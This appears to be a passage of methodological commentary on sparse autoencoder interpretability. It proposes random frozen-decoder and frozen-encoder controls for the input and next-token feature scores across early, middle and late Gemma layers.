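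Li's vision experiments also included frozen random decoders, and none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting had matching effects. This contrast is weaker than it seems because a trained direction rarely has a close counterpart among a few thousand random ones, and by Li's formula a pair with a low decoder cosine can't add similar vectors to the layer.

To test the input score, an analyst could train the frozen-decoder and frozen-encoder controls on an early, a middle and a late layer, and score them with the same texts and the same mismatched-pair baseline as the trained autoencoder. If the controls score almost as high as trained features in Gemma's early layers, the high scores there come mostly from tied embeddings and the fitting procedure. In late layers, the input score would be near zero for both controls and trained features, so the next-token score would be more useful. The next-token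 score needs the same controls, because a late residual stream contains the model's predictions, and a random direction will tend to fire where the model already predicts the tokens closest to that direction.
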